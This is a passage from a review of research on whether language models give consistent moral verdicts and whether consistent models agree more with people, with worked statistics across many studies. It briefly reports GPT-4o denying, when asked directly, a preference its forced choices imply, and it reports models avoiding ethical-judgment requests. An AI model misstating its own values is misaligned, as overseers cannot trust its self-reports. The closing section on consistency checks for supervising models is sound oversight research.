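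| 68% | 74.8 | 74.7 | about equal |
| 50% | 65.9 | 71.1 | Gemma-7b |
| 10% | 45.9 | 62.9 | Gemma-7b |

Neither model changed between the rows. MoralChoice is close to the 50% row only because its clear and ambiguous sets happen to be similar in size. Nothing suggests that people seeking moral advice from chatbots ask clear and ambiguous questions in equal numbers.

Only 10 of the 66 possible pairs among the twelve models change order between the clear and ambiguous scenarios under the Context Swap, so rankings within one study are fairly safe to rely on. Comparing scores between studies is much riskier, because the average score for the same twelve models ranges from 86.5% to 51.6% depending on which set of scenarios they answer.

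The mix of questions can also distort comparisons between consistency and accuracy. ETHICS and similar benchmarks leave out most of the questions that divide people. If a researcher measures accuracy on such a benchmark and consistency on hard dilemmas, a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo in the table would look accurate but inconsistent, even if it rarely changed its answers on the benchmark. Researchers can avoid this by reporting consistency separately for each level of human agreement, or by weighting the levels the same way for every model.

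## Are larger and more capable models more consistent?

Results on model size are mixed so far. SaGE scores rose with size among the OPT models, but Llama-2-7b outscored the much larger Llama-2-70b in some swap tests. Larger studies also disagree, mostly because they measure different properties. A model can give firm answers that aren't consistent with one another, and it can have a consistent set of answers even if some of them change with the wording of the question.

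### Do a model's choices fit one ranking?

The best-known evidence that consistency grows with capability comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked models which of two they would prefer. They asked each question ten times with the options in each order.

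They then fitted a utility model, which gives every event a score. The score of event $x$ varies from one reply to the next around an average $\mu_x$, with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The chance that a model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$\Phi(d),\qquad\text{with}\quad d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ averages 1, $y$ averages 0 and both variances are 1, the model should pick $x$ 76% of the time. If scores fitted to some of a model's choices also predict its other choices, the model's choices nearly follow a single ranking.

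A second test counts cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles, so random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The largest models produced cycles less than 1% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that fit improved and cycles became rarer as models got larger and scored higher on MMLU. A related test used uncertain events, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028. The value of such an event should equal the average value of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. The gap between the two had a correlation of −0.68 with MMLU accuracy. With the 23 models that the main text counts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.85 to −0.37. That is probably too narrow, because many of the models are close relatives. (The appendix lists 33 models, of which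 14 are Qwen models and nine are Llama models.)

The fall in cycles is harder to interpret than it looks, because a hesitant model produces cycles even if it has a perfectly good ranking. The chance of a cycle is

$$P(\text{cycle})=p_{xy}\,p_{yz}\,p_{zx}+p_{yx}\,p_{zy}\,p_{xz},$$

where $p_{xy}$ is the chance of picking $x$ over $y$. Suppose two models both rank $x$ above $y$ above $z$. One picks the better of two neighbours 60% of the time and $x$ over $z$ 70% of the time, which gives cycles 22% of the time. The other does so 95% and 99% of the time, which gives about 1%. So larger models might have the same kind of ranking as smaller ones and just state it more firmly. Firmness alone isn't enough, though. A model with a fixed but random preference for every pair would still produce cycles 25% of the time, so the largest models must have something close to a real ranking.

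Mazeika and colleagues average each model's choices over the two option orders, so a model that always picks "A" is recorded as having a 50–50 preference. They interpret always picking "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference. Their evidence is that averaging makes the utilities predict other choices better. But averaging would also help if always picking "A" were an error, because it would cancel the error out. The swap tests by Zhou and colleagues count the same behavior as a complete failure.

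Mazeika and colleagues found that the share of replies in which a model picks the same event, averaged across both orders of the options, tends to rise with capability. This is their most direct evidence that capable models give the same answer when only the presentation changes. If the share is $\bar p$, a reply from one order matches a reply from the other with probability at least $2\bar p-1$, so a share of 0.95 guarantees consistency of at least 0.90 when the options are swapped.

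Their tests of other changes to the questions cover too few models to show whether larger or more capable models are more consistent. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions and renamed the options. The utilities stayed similar for both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Some individual answers could still have changed, particularly when a model was choosing between events it values almost equally.

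A coherent ranking can also be a bad one. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly. Its answers can therefore be coherent across forced choices but inconsistent with its answers to direct questions.

### Choosing tasks and then doing them

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out whatever they chose, because merely stating a preference has no consequences for the model. In one experiment, a model picked which of two questions to answer and then answered it. In another, it picked one of two work tasks and started on it.

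They measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score, because many of the models score near the top of MMLU. Cycles again became rarer as capability rose. However, some models strongly favoured whichever option came first or second. Since the researchers randomised the positions, a model that always picks the first option produces as many cycles as a coin-tosser. Removing the models with a strong position bias changes the results (intervals calculated from the published correlations):

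| Choices between | Models | Correlation of capability with cycles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | all 20 | −0.67 | −0.86 to −0.32 |
| Questions | 14 without strong bias | −0.60 | −0.86 to −0.10 |
| Work tasks | 13 without strong bias | −0.25 | −0.70 to 0.35 |

Wang and colleagues prefer to keep all the models, since a model whose choices form a cycle is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for describing the models, but the cause matters for predicting how consistency will change as models improve. If capability helps mainly by removing position bias, it will stop improving consistency once the bias is gone. The results for questions suggest that capability does more than remove this bias, but the results for work tasks are too imprecise to tell.

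The study replicates the general pattern in *Utility Engineering*, but with choices about work rather than moral verdicts. One of its categories was requests for ethical judgments, which all 20 models tended to avoid.

### Improving one option step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that earlier tests were too easy. If a model prefers one thing to another, it should still prefer it after someone improves it. They tested this as follows:

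1. Claude Opus 4.6 took statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. A ladder about a generator, for example, could run from a poor one to an excellent one.
2. GPT-5.5 checked whether the versions were in a clear order, and the team kept 100 ladders.
3. Each tested model compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, with the options in both orders.
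4. For each ladder and comparison statement, the team plotted how often the model chose the ladder version and checked whether this win rate ever fell as the version improved.

Each model produces 3,000 such curves. Strict monotonicity, the main score, is the share that never fall. The team also counted the curves with a statistically detectable trend across the seven versions. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the results were:

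| Model | Reasoning | Picks the better version directly (%) | Curves that never fall (%) | Curves with a detectable trend (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | off | 95.8 | 25.3 | 86.1 |
| Mini | off | 98.4 | 54.1 | 82.3 |
| Standard | off | 99.0 | 41.3 | 77.2 |
| Nano | on | 98.5 | 58.2 | 76.8 |
| Mini | on | 99.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| Standard | on | 99.4 | 58.6 | 66.3 |

Mini, the middle-sized model, has the highest strict monotonicity whether reasoning is on or off. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't come from scale. They suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger model's output, may make the small model more coherent than the larger one. But distillation doesn't easily explain why Nano, which is even smaller than Mini, has the lowest score.

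The table also shows an advantage for larger models. When models directly compare two versions from the same ladder, accuracy rises from Nano to Mini to Standard in both settings. The differences are small because all the scores are close to 100%.

A more serious problem with strict monotonicity is that flat curves pass. A model that always picks "A" would score 100%, because half the comparisons put the ladder version first, giving every version a win rate of exactly 50%. A flat curve can also be sensible, since someone who cares far more about curing a disease than about owning a generator won't change their mind when the generator improves. Neither kind of flat curve shows how the model responds to improvements.

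The ranking of models depends on which score is used. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest strict monotonicity, at 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves have a detectable trend, the lowest in the study. Ajayi and colleagues note that its curves are unusually flat. Across all 16 model configurations, the two scores have a correlation of −0.54, so models whose curves rarely reverse direction also tend to have fewer curves with a detectable trend.

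The score is also very sensitive to noise. Each point on a curve comes from 20 replies, and one stray reply late in the curve is enough to make it fall. If a model preferred the ladder version 99% of the time at every step, with independent errors, only about 31% of its curves would pass. The team ran the models at temperature 0, which should reduce this noise but may not eliminate it.

The GPT-5.4 results show that strict monotonicity doesn't simply rise with size, but they are weak evidence about coherence in general. Across model families, strict monotonicity doesn't simply rise with capability either. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 60.0% and GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored 58.6%, although they are at opposite ends of the capability index that Wang and colleagues used (12 and 57).

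Reasoning before answering had a clearer effect within the GPT-5.4 family, raising scores by 17 to 33 points. The gains were much smaller for Claude Opus 4.6 (4.1 points) and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super (2.1 points). The score of GLM-4.5, a Chinese open model, fell by 8.8 points.

Monotonicity was lowest on personal freedom and religion. Ajayi and colleagues attribute this to disagreement in the training data, which would fit the finding that models are less consistent on questions that divide people. But only four of the 100 ladders cover those two topics, and one of those is about religion. Another 44 are about US politics and personal finances, so the study isn't mainly about moral questions.

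### Newer models give firmer moral verdicts

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tested 22 models on 302 ambiguous moral dilemmas from MoralChoice, collecting 60 replies to each across three question forms and both orders of the answer options. In 19 of the models, the median probability of choosing the rule-breaking action was below 0.5. For most developers, newer models tended to be less likely than older ones to break the rules, often with probabilities below 0.25. In the original survey by Scherrer and colleagues, most models' answers to such dilemmas had been uncertain.

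These probabilities are averages over wordings, so they don't measure consistency directly, but they limit how inconsistent a model can be. If a model breaks the rule in 5% of its replies across all wordings, its replies to two different wordings must match at least 90% of the time. If it breaks the rule in 25% of replies, that minimum falls to 50%. At 50%, the model could be answering at random or giving opposite verdicts under different wordings, because the average would be the same in both cases.

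This result compares models by release date rather than size. Newer models usually differ from older ones in size, data and training, so we can't tell from the trend which of these made the verdicts firmer.

A firm verdict can still change for a good reason. The same study added morally relevant details to the dilemmas, such as making the hostages in one scenario members of your family. This usually made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, and models with firm initial verdicts shifted about as much as the others. In a correlational analysis, sensitivity to these details was associated with parameter count, the amount of training data and whether the model was open. If larger models respond differently to relevant details, a test that counts every changed verdict as an inconsistency will mix this difference with sensitivity to wording.

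In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) show how the same confusion can arise with moral principles. They gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Another model classified the reasons the models gave for their choices as consequentialist (based on outcomes, such as the number of lives saved) or deontological (based on rules and duties, such as treating people equally).

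Across all dilemmas, the balance between consequentialist and deontological reasons had no clear relation to MMLU scores (r = −0.23, p = 0.22). But more capable models gave more consequentialist reasons when one group was larger and more deontological reasons when the groups were equal. They would therefore score lower on a measure of how closely models stick to one moral theory, even though it makes sense to count lives only when the numbers differ.

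Samway and colleagues also varied whether the prompt asked for reasons before or after the decision, while keeping the dilemma the same. Models saved 79% of the extra lives they could have saved when they reasoned first, but 64% when they decided first. So at least 15% of the choices changed, weighted by the number of lives at stake. They report that this trend correlates with capability at 0.51. If that figure refers to the size of the shift, more capable models tend to be more sensitive to whether they reason first. This isn't a fair test of paraphrase consistency, because reasoning first gives the model more to work with before it decides.

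### Does post-training explain more than size?

The strongest evidence that consistency doesn't simply increase with model size comes from *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025). In this study, 15 models were asked to play 100 characters and answer 30 questions about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model answered every question ten times per character, at a temperature of 0.1.

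The robustness score is $R=1/\bar\sigma$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation of the ten ratings. It measures resampling consistency, since the wording never changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108, while DeepSeek V3 and two Grok models scored about 3.3.

The 33-fold difference looks large because taking the reciprocal magnifies differences between small numbers. The average standard deviations are about 0.01 and 0.30 of a scale point. A model that gives the same rating nine times out of ten and a neighbouring one the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.30, so even the least robust models are fairly steady at this temperature.

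Grouping the 15 models into six families explains 96.3% of the variance in the logarithm of robustness, whereas six random groups would explain about 36%. This leaves little variance for model size to explain. The standard deviation within families is only about a fifth of the overall standard deviation, even though the GPT family ranges from GPT-4.1 Nano to the full GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

Costa and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on post-training, the training that follows initial training on text prediction. This is plausible because post-training usually rewards some answers over others, which could concentrate a model's probability on one rating. But models from one developer may also share their initial training data, their architecture and the software that serves them. The experiment can't separate the effects of these factors from those of post-training, because it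 included no models from before post-training.

Samway and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of post-training. They compared four open models before and after direct preference optimisation, a stage of post-training that teaches a model to favour the answers people preferred. Each model kept its size and initial training. Afterwards, all four chose to save the larger group more often. Tülu 3 70B, for instance, went from saving 80% of the extra lives it could have saved to saving 88%. Post-training can therefore change moral verdicts without any change in model size, but these results don't show that it makes verdicts more consistent when someone rewords the question.

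*Incoherent Values?* seems to show an even larger difference, with GLM-4.5 scoring 10.1% on strict monotonicity before post-training and 79.5% after it. But the paper scored the earlier version from its word probabilities instead of its replies. Exact ties between probabilities are very rare, so the earlier version had almost no flat curves to raise its score, which probably explains some of the gap. Curves that move in only one direction fit the earlier version's results almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.964, the second highest in the study.

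Post-training also makes the positive results for size harder to interpret. The models in *Utility Engineering* range from Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The more capable ones tend to be newer, so they may also have had better post-training. A correlation between consistency and MMLU scores can't separate the effect of better post-training from that of greater general ability. Comparing sizes within one family helps only if the developer trained every size the same way, which may not be the case because smaller models are sometimes distilled from larger ones.

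### Why the results diverge

Some of the disagreement disappears when the same simple behaviours go through each test. The table shows the scores that four imaginary models would get, in percent:

| What the model does | Same reply when repeated | Same choice when options swap | Cycles | Curves that never fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows one sensible ranking with certainty | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
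| Always picks option A | 100 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| Has a fixed but random preference for each pair | 100 | 100 | 25 | 6 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 25 | under 1 |

Only the first model does well in all four columns. A model that always picks "A" gets perfect scores for repetition and strict monotonicity but fails when the options are swapped. A model with random but fixed preferences passes the swap test, although its choices don't fit together coherently. None of the columns measures consistency across paraphrases. A model could follow one perfectly consistent ranking when a question uses "kill" and a different one when it uses "end the life of".

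The link between capability and consistency also depends on which models a study includes. Studies that include small or old models will often find a strong link, because some of those models choose an option by its label or position. The link can also reverse if a study keeps the options in the same order, as *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* did, because choosing this way then looks perfectly consistent.

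Among models that no longer have this habit, the link is less certain. Wang and colleagues still found it in their experiment with questions, but the evidence from GPT-5.4 and the persona study suggests that training and reasoning settings can matter more than size. The best-supported claim is that more capable models are usually more decisive and less affected by the order of the options. This should help them on moral swap tests, but their verdicts may still change after a paraphrase.

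There is less evidence on models released in 2026. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and Ajayi and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but neither study gave the models reworded versions of the same moral dilemma. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* reworded clinical cases for three frontier models, but the models changed their answers so rarely that it would take many questions to tell which is the most consistent.

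## Do more consistent models agree more with people?

Researchers have rarely measured both consistency and human agreement for the same models. Jiao and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between the two across five models, but part of it may come from how they scored consistency. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, measured the two separately for seven models.

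### Seven models against Reddit

The models judged 10,826 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. A model could blame the other party, the narrator, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. The human verdict on each post was the one given in its highest-scoring comment.

In one post, the narrator refuses to buy emergency contraception for her sister, who is too anxious to ask for it in the shop. The top comment blamed the narrator for risking her sister's future. Most of the models weighed only the anxiety, and between them they reached four different verdicts.

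Each model judged every post three times with the same prompt (GPT-4 only twice), so the study measures resampling consistency. Both scores below are Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement.

| Model | Self-consistency | Agreement with Reddit | Most common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.89 | 0.17 | other party at fault (87%) |
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.34 | other party at fault (75%) |
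| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | −0.52 | no one at fault (39%) |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 0.65 | 0.21 | other party at fault (88%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 0.16 | other party at fault (55%) |
| Gemma 7B | 0.41 | −0.03 | other party at fault (61%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.37 | −0.29 | narrator at fault (79%) |

The two columns of scores have a correlation of 0.43. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.48 to 0.89, so the data fit anything from a moderate negative relation to a very strong positive one. Leaving out Mistral raises the correlation to 0.84.

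Mistral is the clearest example of a model that is fairly consistent but whose verdicts differ greatly from people's. It blamed no one or everyone in 75% of posts, while Reddit users reached each of those verdicts about 2% of the time. At the top of the table, Claude Haiku is slightly more consistent than GPT-4 but agrees with Reddit users half as much.

Mistral's published alpha of −0.52 is too low to be the usual alpha for unordered categories. Given how often Mistral and Reddit used each verdict, that alpha would be about −0.38 even if they had disagreed on every post. One likely explanation is that the software treated the verdicts as numbers, so that some pairs counted as further apart than others. Numbering the verdicts from 0 to 4 in the order the paper lists them, and assuming that the models and Reddit judged independently, gives about −0.54 for Mistral and −0.28 for Llama 2, close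 to the published −0.52 and −0.29.

If that explanation is right, the scores depend partly on an arbitrary ordering of the verdicts, and the correlation of 0.43 is even less certain than its interval shows. Mistral and Llama 2 would still be the bottom two, because the shares of each verdict limit their agreement with Reddit to at most about 20% and 22% of posts, while each of the other five models must agree with it on at least 31%.

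Correcting for chance also matters a lot on this forum, because Reddit blamed the other party in 76.4% of posts. A model that always blamed the other party would be perfectly consistent and match Reddit 76.4% of the time, but the usual alpha would be about −0.10, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

A model's repeated verdicts on a post gave some indication of how commenters judged it. For most of the models, though not Llama 2 or Gemma, the more often a model blamed the narrator across its three runs, the larger the share of commenters who did so too. The share of commenters giving a verdict also rose with the number of models that chose it, most steeply when three to five of the seven did.

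The later Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva shows how far apart consistent models can be. Each of its four models gave the same verdict in all three runs on more than 86% of dilemmas, but two different models agreed on only 70.8% on average. When two models disagree, at most one of them can match the human verdict. So if a pair agrees on a share $c$ of dilemmas, its average agreement with people can be at most

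$$\frac{1+c}{2}.$$

For these models, that limit is about 85% on average, and 82% for the pair that agreed least. It holds for any set of human verdicts, so some of these models must disagree with people fairly often, however consistent they are.

### Larger models and the Moral Machine

Consistency and human agreement could be correlated without either affecting the other if more capable models were more consistent and also agreed more with people. The evidence that more capable models are more consistent is mixed.

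The largest test of whether they are closer to people is *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026). It uses the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto generated 10,000 such dilemmas and gave them to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters. Some configurations are the same model with extended reasoning on or off, and those that used extended reasoning answered only the first 5,000 dilemmas.

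The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as whether the people at risk are young or old and whether they are crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much changing it alters the probability of a choice on average, with the other factors varying at random. If a model spares a group 70% of the time when it is the larger one and 30% when it is the smaller one, the effect of group size is 0.4. The distance between a model and people combines the differences on all nine factors:

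$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left(e_k^{\text{model}}-e_k^{\text{human}}\right)^2}.$$

A model that differs from people by 0.1 on every factor has a distance of 0.3. A model that differs by 0.3 on a single factor and matches people on the rest has the same distance, but it might be much more worrying if that factor is social status.

Larger models' moral judgments were closer to people's, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between size and distance. Distance fell roughly as $S^{-0.10}$, where $S$ is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters therefore cut the distance by about 21% ($10^{-0.10}\approx0.79$), and halving it would take about a thousand times as many. Size accounted for half the variation in the logarithm of distance. After Takemoto adjusted for model family, release date and reasoning, distance fell slightly faster with size, as $S^{-0.12}$. Release date made no detectable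 difference, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear.

Extended reasoning also brought models, mainly smaller ones, closer to people. The published coefficients imply that it cuts that distance by about 30% in a model with 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion. The predicted benefit disappears at around 550 billion.

Takemoto also reports that larger models cluster more tightly around the trend and describes this as more reliable and consistent moral judgment. But the scatter measures differences between models, with one point for each configuration. Models could all be equally far from human judgments even if each changed its verdicts from run to run, and perfectly consistent models could still vary widely in how closely they match people.

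Consistency can still affect the distance, because random answers pull every effect towards zero. Suppose group size has an effect of 0.5 on people's choices. A model that answers at random has an effect of 0 and misses by 0.5. If it becomes more consistent and its effect reaches 0.5, it matches people exactly. If it then saves the larger group every time, its effect is 1 and it misses by 0.5 again. Some of the improvement in larger models may therefore come from less random answers rather than different preferences. Perfectly consistent models would overshoot the human effects, which are averages over people who disagree with one another.

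### A study in which capable models move away

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, reports the opposite trend. The study uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Kirgis asked 21 models to rate the behaviour in 116 short scenes from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). In one scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The human ratings came from an earlier survey of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

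On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was widest for loyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers train for directly. Almost every company's larger and more capable models were further from the human average than its smaller or earlier ones.

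| | Takemoto | Kirgis |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 75 configurations, many of them small | 21, most of them commercial |
| Task | choose who survives a crash | rate how wrong an act is |
| Human baseline | worldwide volunteers, mostly from Western countries | one representative US sample |
| Capability | parameter count | larger and newer models from the same company |
| Evidence for the trend | correlation and regression | positions on a two-dimensional plot |

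Takemoto's study provides stronger evidence for a trend than Kirgis's. Kirgis's plot shows only the two directions in which ratings varied most, and the paper gives no figure for the correlation between capability and distance. Kirgis calls the results preliminary and names the small number of questions and the single human sample as the main weaknesses.

Both trends could be real. Takemoto's smallest models may struggle with the task, so they have a lot of room to improve. Most of Kirgis's models are well past that point. Greater capability might bring models closer to people up to some level, after which developers' training moves them towards values the average American doesn't share. Testing this would require putting both sets of questions to one set of models that covers the whole range of capability.

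Two small model families tested by Machidon and colleagues fit neither trend neatly. On their items from ETHICS, Gemma's agreement with the human majority rose from 78.5% to 85.9% between the 12-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions. Nearly all of that gain came from the utilitarian items, where the smaller model had scored close to chance. On the justice items, the larger model did worse (73% against 81%). In the related GaMS family, the two sizes differed by 0.1 percentage points overall.

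### Holding capability fixed

A correlation between consistency and human agreement can come entirely from capability. Take eight invented models, four weak and four strong, with these scores in percent:

| Group | Consistency and agreement of each model |
|---|---|
| Weak | 60 and 60, 60 and 70, 70 and 60, 70 and 70 |
| Strong | 80 and 80, 80 and 90, 90 and 80, 90 and 90 |

Within each group, a model's consistency doesn't help predict its agreement with people. Across all eight models, the correlation is 0.80 because the strong models score higher on both.

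A partial correlation removes the part that a third variable explains. With $x$ for consistency, $y$ for human agreement and $z$ for capability, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

In the example, belonging to the strong group has a correlation of 0.894 with each score. The numerator is then $0.80-0.894^2$, which is zero after rounding, so the scores are uncorrelated once capability is held fixed.

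Capability alone could plausibly produce the correlation of 0.43 between consistency and human agreement in the seven-model Reddit study. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.60 between capability and preference cycles among models without a strong position bias, which suggests something like 0.6 between capability and consistency. Takemoto's result suggests about 0.73 between capability and human agreement. If consistency had no link with human agreement apart from capability, the correlation between them would be $0.6\times0.73\approx0.44$. The close match with 0.43 is partly luck, since the three figures come from different models and measures.

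The answer would be very different if Kirgis is right about the direction of the trend. If capability had a correlation of −0.3 with human agreement and everything else stayed the same, the partial correlation would be 0.80, because consistent models would agree with people despite being more capable.

The seven models allow only a crude direct check. The four that came from companies' paid services are probably more capable than the three small open ones, so group can stand in for capability. Controlling for group changes the correlation from 0.43 to −0.42, with a confidence interval from −0.92 to 0.60. Without Mistral, the partial correlation is 0.35. Seven models are too few to tell whether consistency matters once capability is accounted for.

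Detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 with 80% power takes about 86 models, one more than for an ordinary correlation. Takemoto's 75 configurations would nearly be enough if someone also measured each one's consistency. Kirgis collected ten separate ratings per scene from 14 models and averaged them, so some of the data for this test may already exist.

### Matching verdicts for different reasons

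Models can also be consistent with one another. On the ETHICS items that Machidon and colleagues relabelled, pairs of frontier models gave the same verdict 91.2% of the time, compared with 88.1% for pairs of human annotators. This shows whether models disagree with people on the same items, not how often one model repeats its own verdict.

They do, to a large extent. Each frontier model differed from the human majority on about 11.4% of items. With two possible verdicts, two models disagree only if exactly one of them differs from the majority. If $b$ is the share of items on which both differ,

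$$2\times0.114-2b=0.088,\qquad\text{so}\quad b\approx0.07.$$

When one frontier model disagrees with the majority, another does too about 61% of the time. If their disagreements were independent, the figure would be 11%. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence of agreement with people than it seems, because a second model often disagrees with the majority in the same cases as the first.

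The models aren't necessarily wrong in all these cases. The three annotators split two to one on about 18% of items, and on some of those the models may have given the verdict that a larger group would have preferred.

Annotators agree with each other about as often as frontier models agree with the human majority, roughly 88% to 89% of the time. The paper's chance-corrected scores exaggerate the difference, with a kappa of 0.755 among annotators and 0.849 to 0.857 between the models and the human majority, because the two calculations use different levels of chance agreement. With the level used for annotators, the best model's kappa would be about 0.77.

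The reasons behind the verdicts differ more than the verdicts do. In the moral principles they ticked for commonsense verdicts, two frontier models overlapped by 0.69 (out of 1), two people by 0.42, and a person and a model by 0.35. Models mentioned respect more often than people did, and honesty and keeping promises less often.

Models can reach the same verdict as people for a different reason. In one item, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the annotators marked it as irrelevant, since stealing a car has nothing to do with whether its driver owes a toll, but every model marked it as morally wrong. Across the items about duties, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), whereas frontier models most often chose "morally wrong"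 (57.0%).

Such a difference could matter if the case changes. If the driver had borrowed the car, the excuse would be just as irrelevant, but there would be no theft to condemn. A model that rejected the original excuse because of the theft might accept the new one, though nobody ran this variation. Machidon and colleagues also warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

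Even the best models could agree closely with people on verdicts but differ in their reasons. Claude and Gemini matched the majority verdict almost equally often, but Gemini's mix of reasons was considerably further from the annotators'.

### How consistent are people?

People also change their moral verdicts, which limits how closely any model can agree with them. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether someone should kill one person to save five in each of six dilemmas. The participants rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with only the characters' names changed.

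Almost half the ratings (49%) changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Another 11% moved to or from the midpoint. Depending on the dilemma, 8% to 20% of ratings crossed the midpoint. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, the same as in an earlier study of this kind.

Most of these changes don't seem to have come from reflection. Participants who reported changing their minds after thinking about or discussing a dilemma accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Among the 241 participants who returned for a third round, those who had changed a verdict between the first two were more likely to change it again, as one would expect of people who were undecided all along.

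People's moral judgments are still unstable when they only have to choose between two options. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In their second experiment, with 82 participants, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on which patient to choose, and 86% to 88% of the time on controversial pairs.

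People were still much more consistent with themselves than with one another. Answers about one pair of patients split 53% to 47%, so two answers from different people would match about half the time. Two answers from the same person would match at least 76% of the time, so most of the disagreement on that question was between people with fairly stable views.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar instability among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. They departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Statistical models trained on each person's choices had error rates 5% to 16% higher for the least stable participants than for the stable ones.

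The ceiling that all this sets depends on what a model has to match:

- **One answer from one person.** If people give their usual answer 86% of the time, a model that always knows that answer will match a single reply 86% of the time. For the seven-point ratings, a retest correlation of 0.66 means that a model predicting who will approve of a given sacrifice can't correlate above about 0.81 ($\sqrt{0.66}$) with one round of answers.
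- **A few annotators.** If pairs of annotators agree on a share $g$ of two-option questions, no model can match them on more than $(1+g)/2$ on average, by the same argument as for pairs of models. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people chose between two actions in 100 everyday dilemmas and agreed pairwise on about 66%, which gives a ceiling of 83%.
- **The majority of a large group.** Individual changes mostly cancel out, so the ceiling is close to 100% unless the group is almost evenly split. A majority of three is much less reliable on such questions. With a 53–47 split, three randomly chosen people will side with the larger group's majority only about 54% of the time.

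Disagreement among people also determines how much a model gains from being more consistent. Suppose a share $p$ of people give the majority verdict on a question, and a model gives it with probability $m$. The chance that the model matches a randomly chosen person is

$$mp+(1-m)(1-p).$$

Raising $m$ by 0.10 changes this by $0.10\times(2p-1)$. That adds 9.8 percentage points on a question where 99% of people agree, and 0.6 on the kidney question, which split people 53–47. If the model usually gives the minority verdict, becoming steadier lowers its agreement with people by the same amounts.

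## How far can a supervisor rely on a consistent moral verdict?

Supervisors often can't tell whether a model's moral verdicts are right, but they can always compare the verdicts with one another. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such comparisons as a way to test models whose answers nobody can grade, including future models that outperform their supervisors. If a model gives contradictory answers to the same question, a supervisor can know that at least one of them is wrong without knowing which.

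A consistency check uses related questions whose correct answers must fit together in a known way. In a paraphrase check, the questions mean the same thing, so the answers should match. Other checks use questions with different meanings. For example, Argentina can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a forecaster shouldn't give Argentina a higher probability of winning the tournament than of getting through the group stage.

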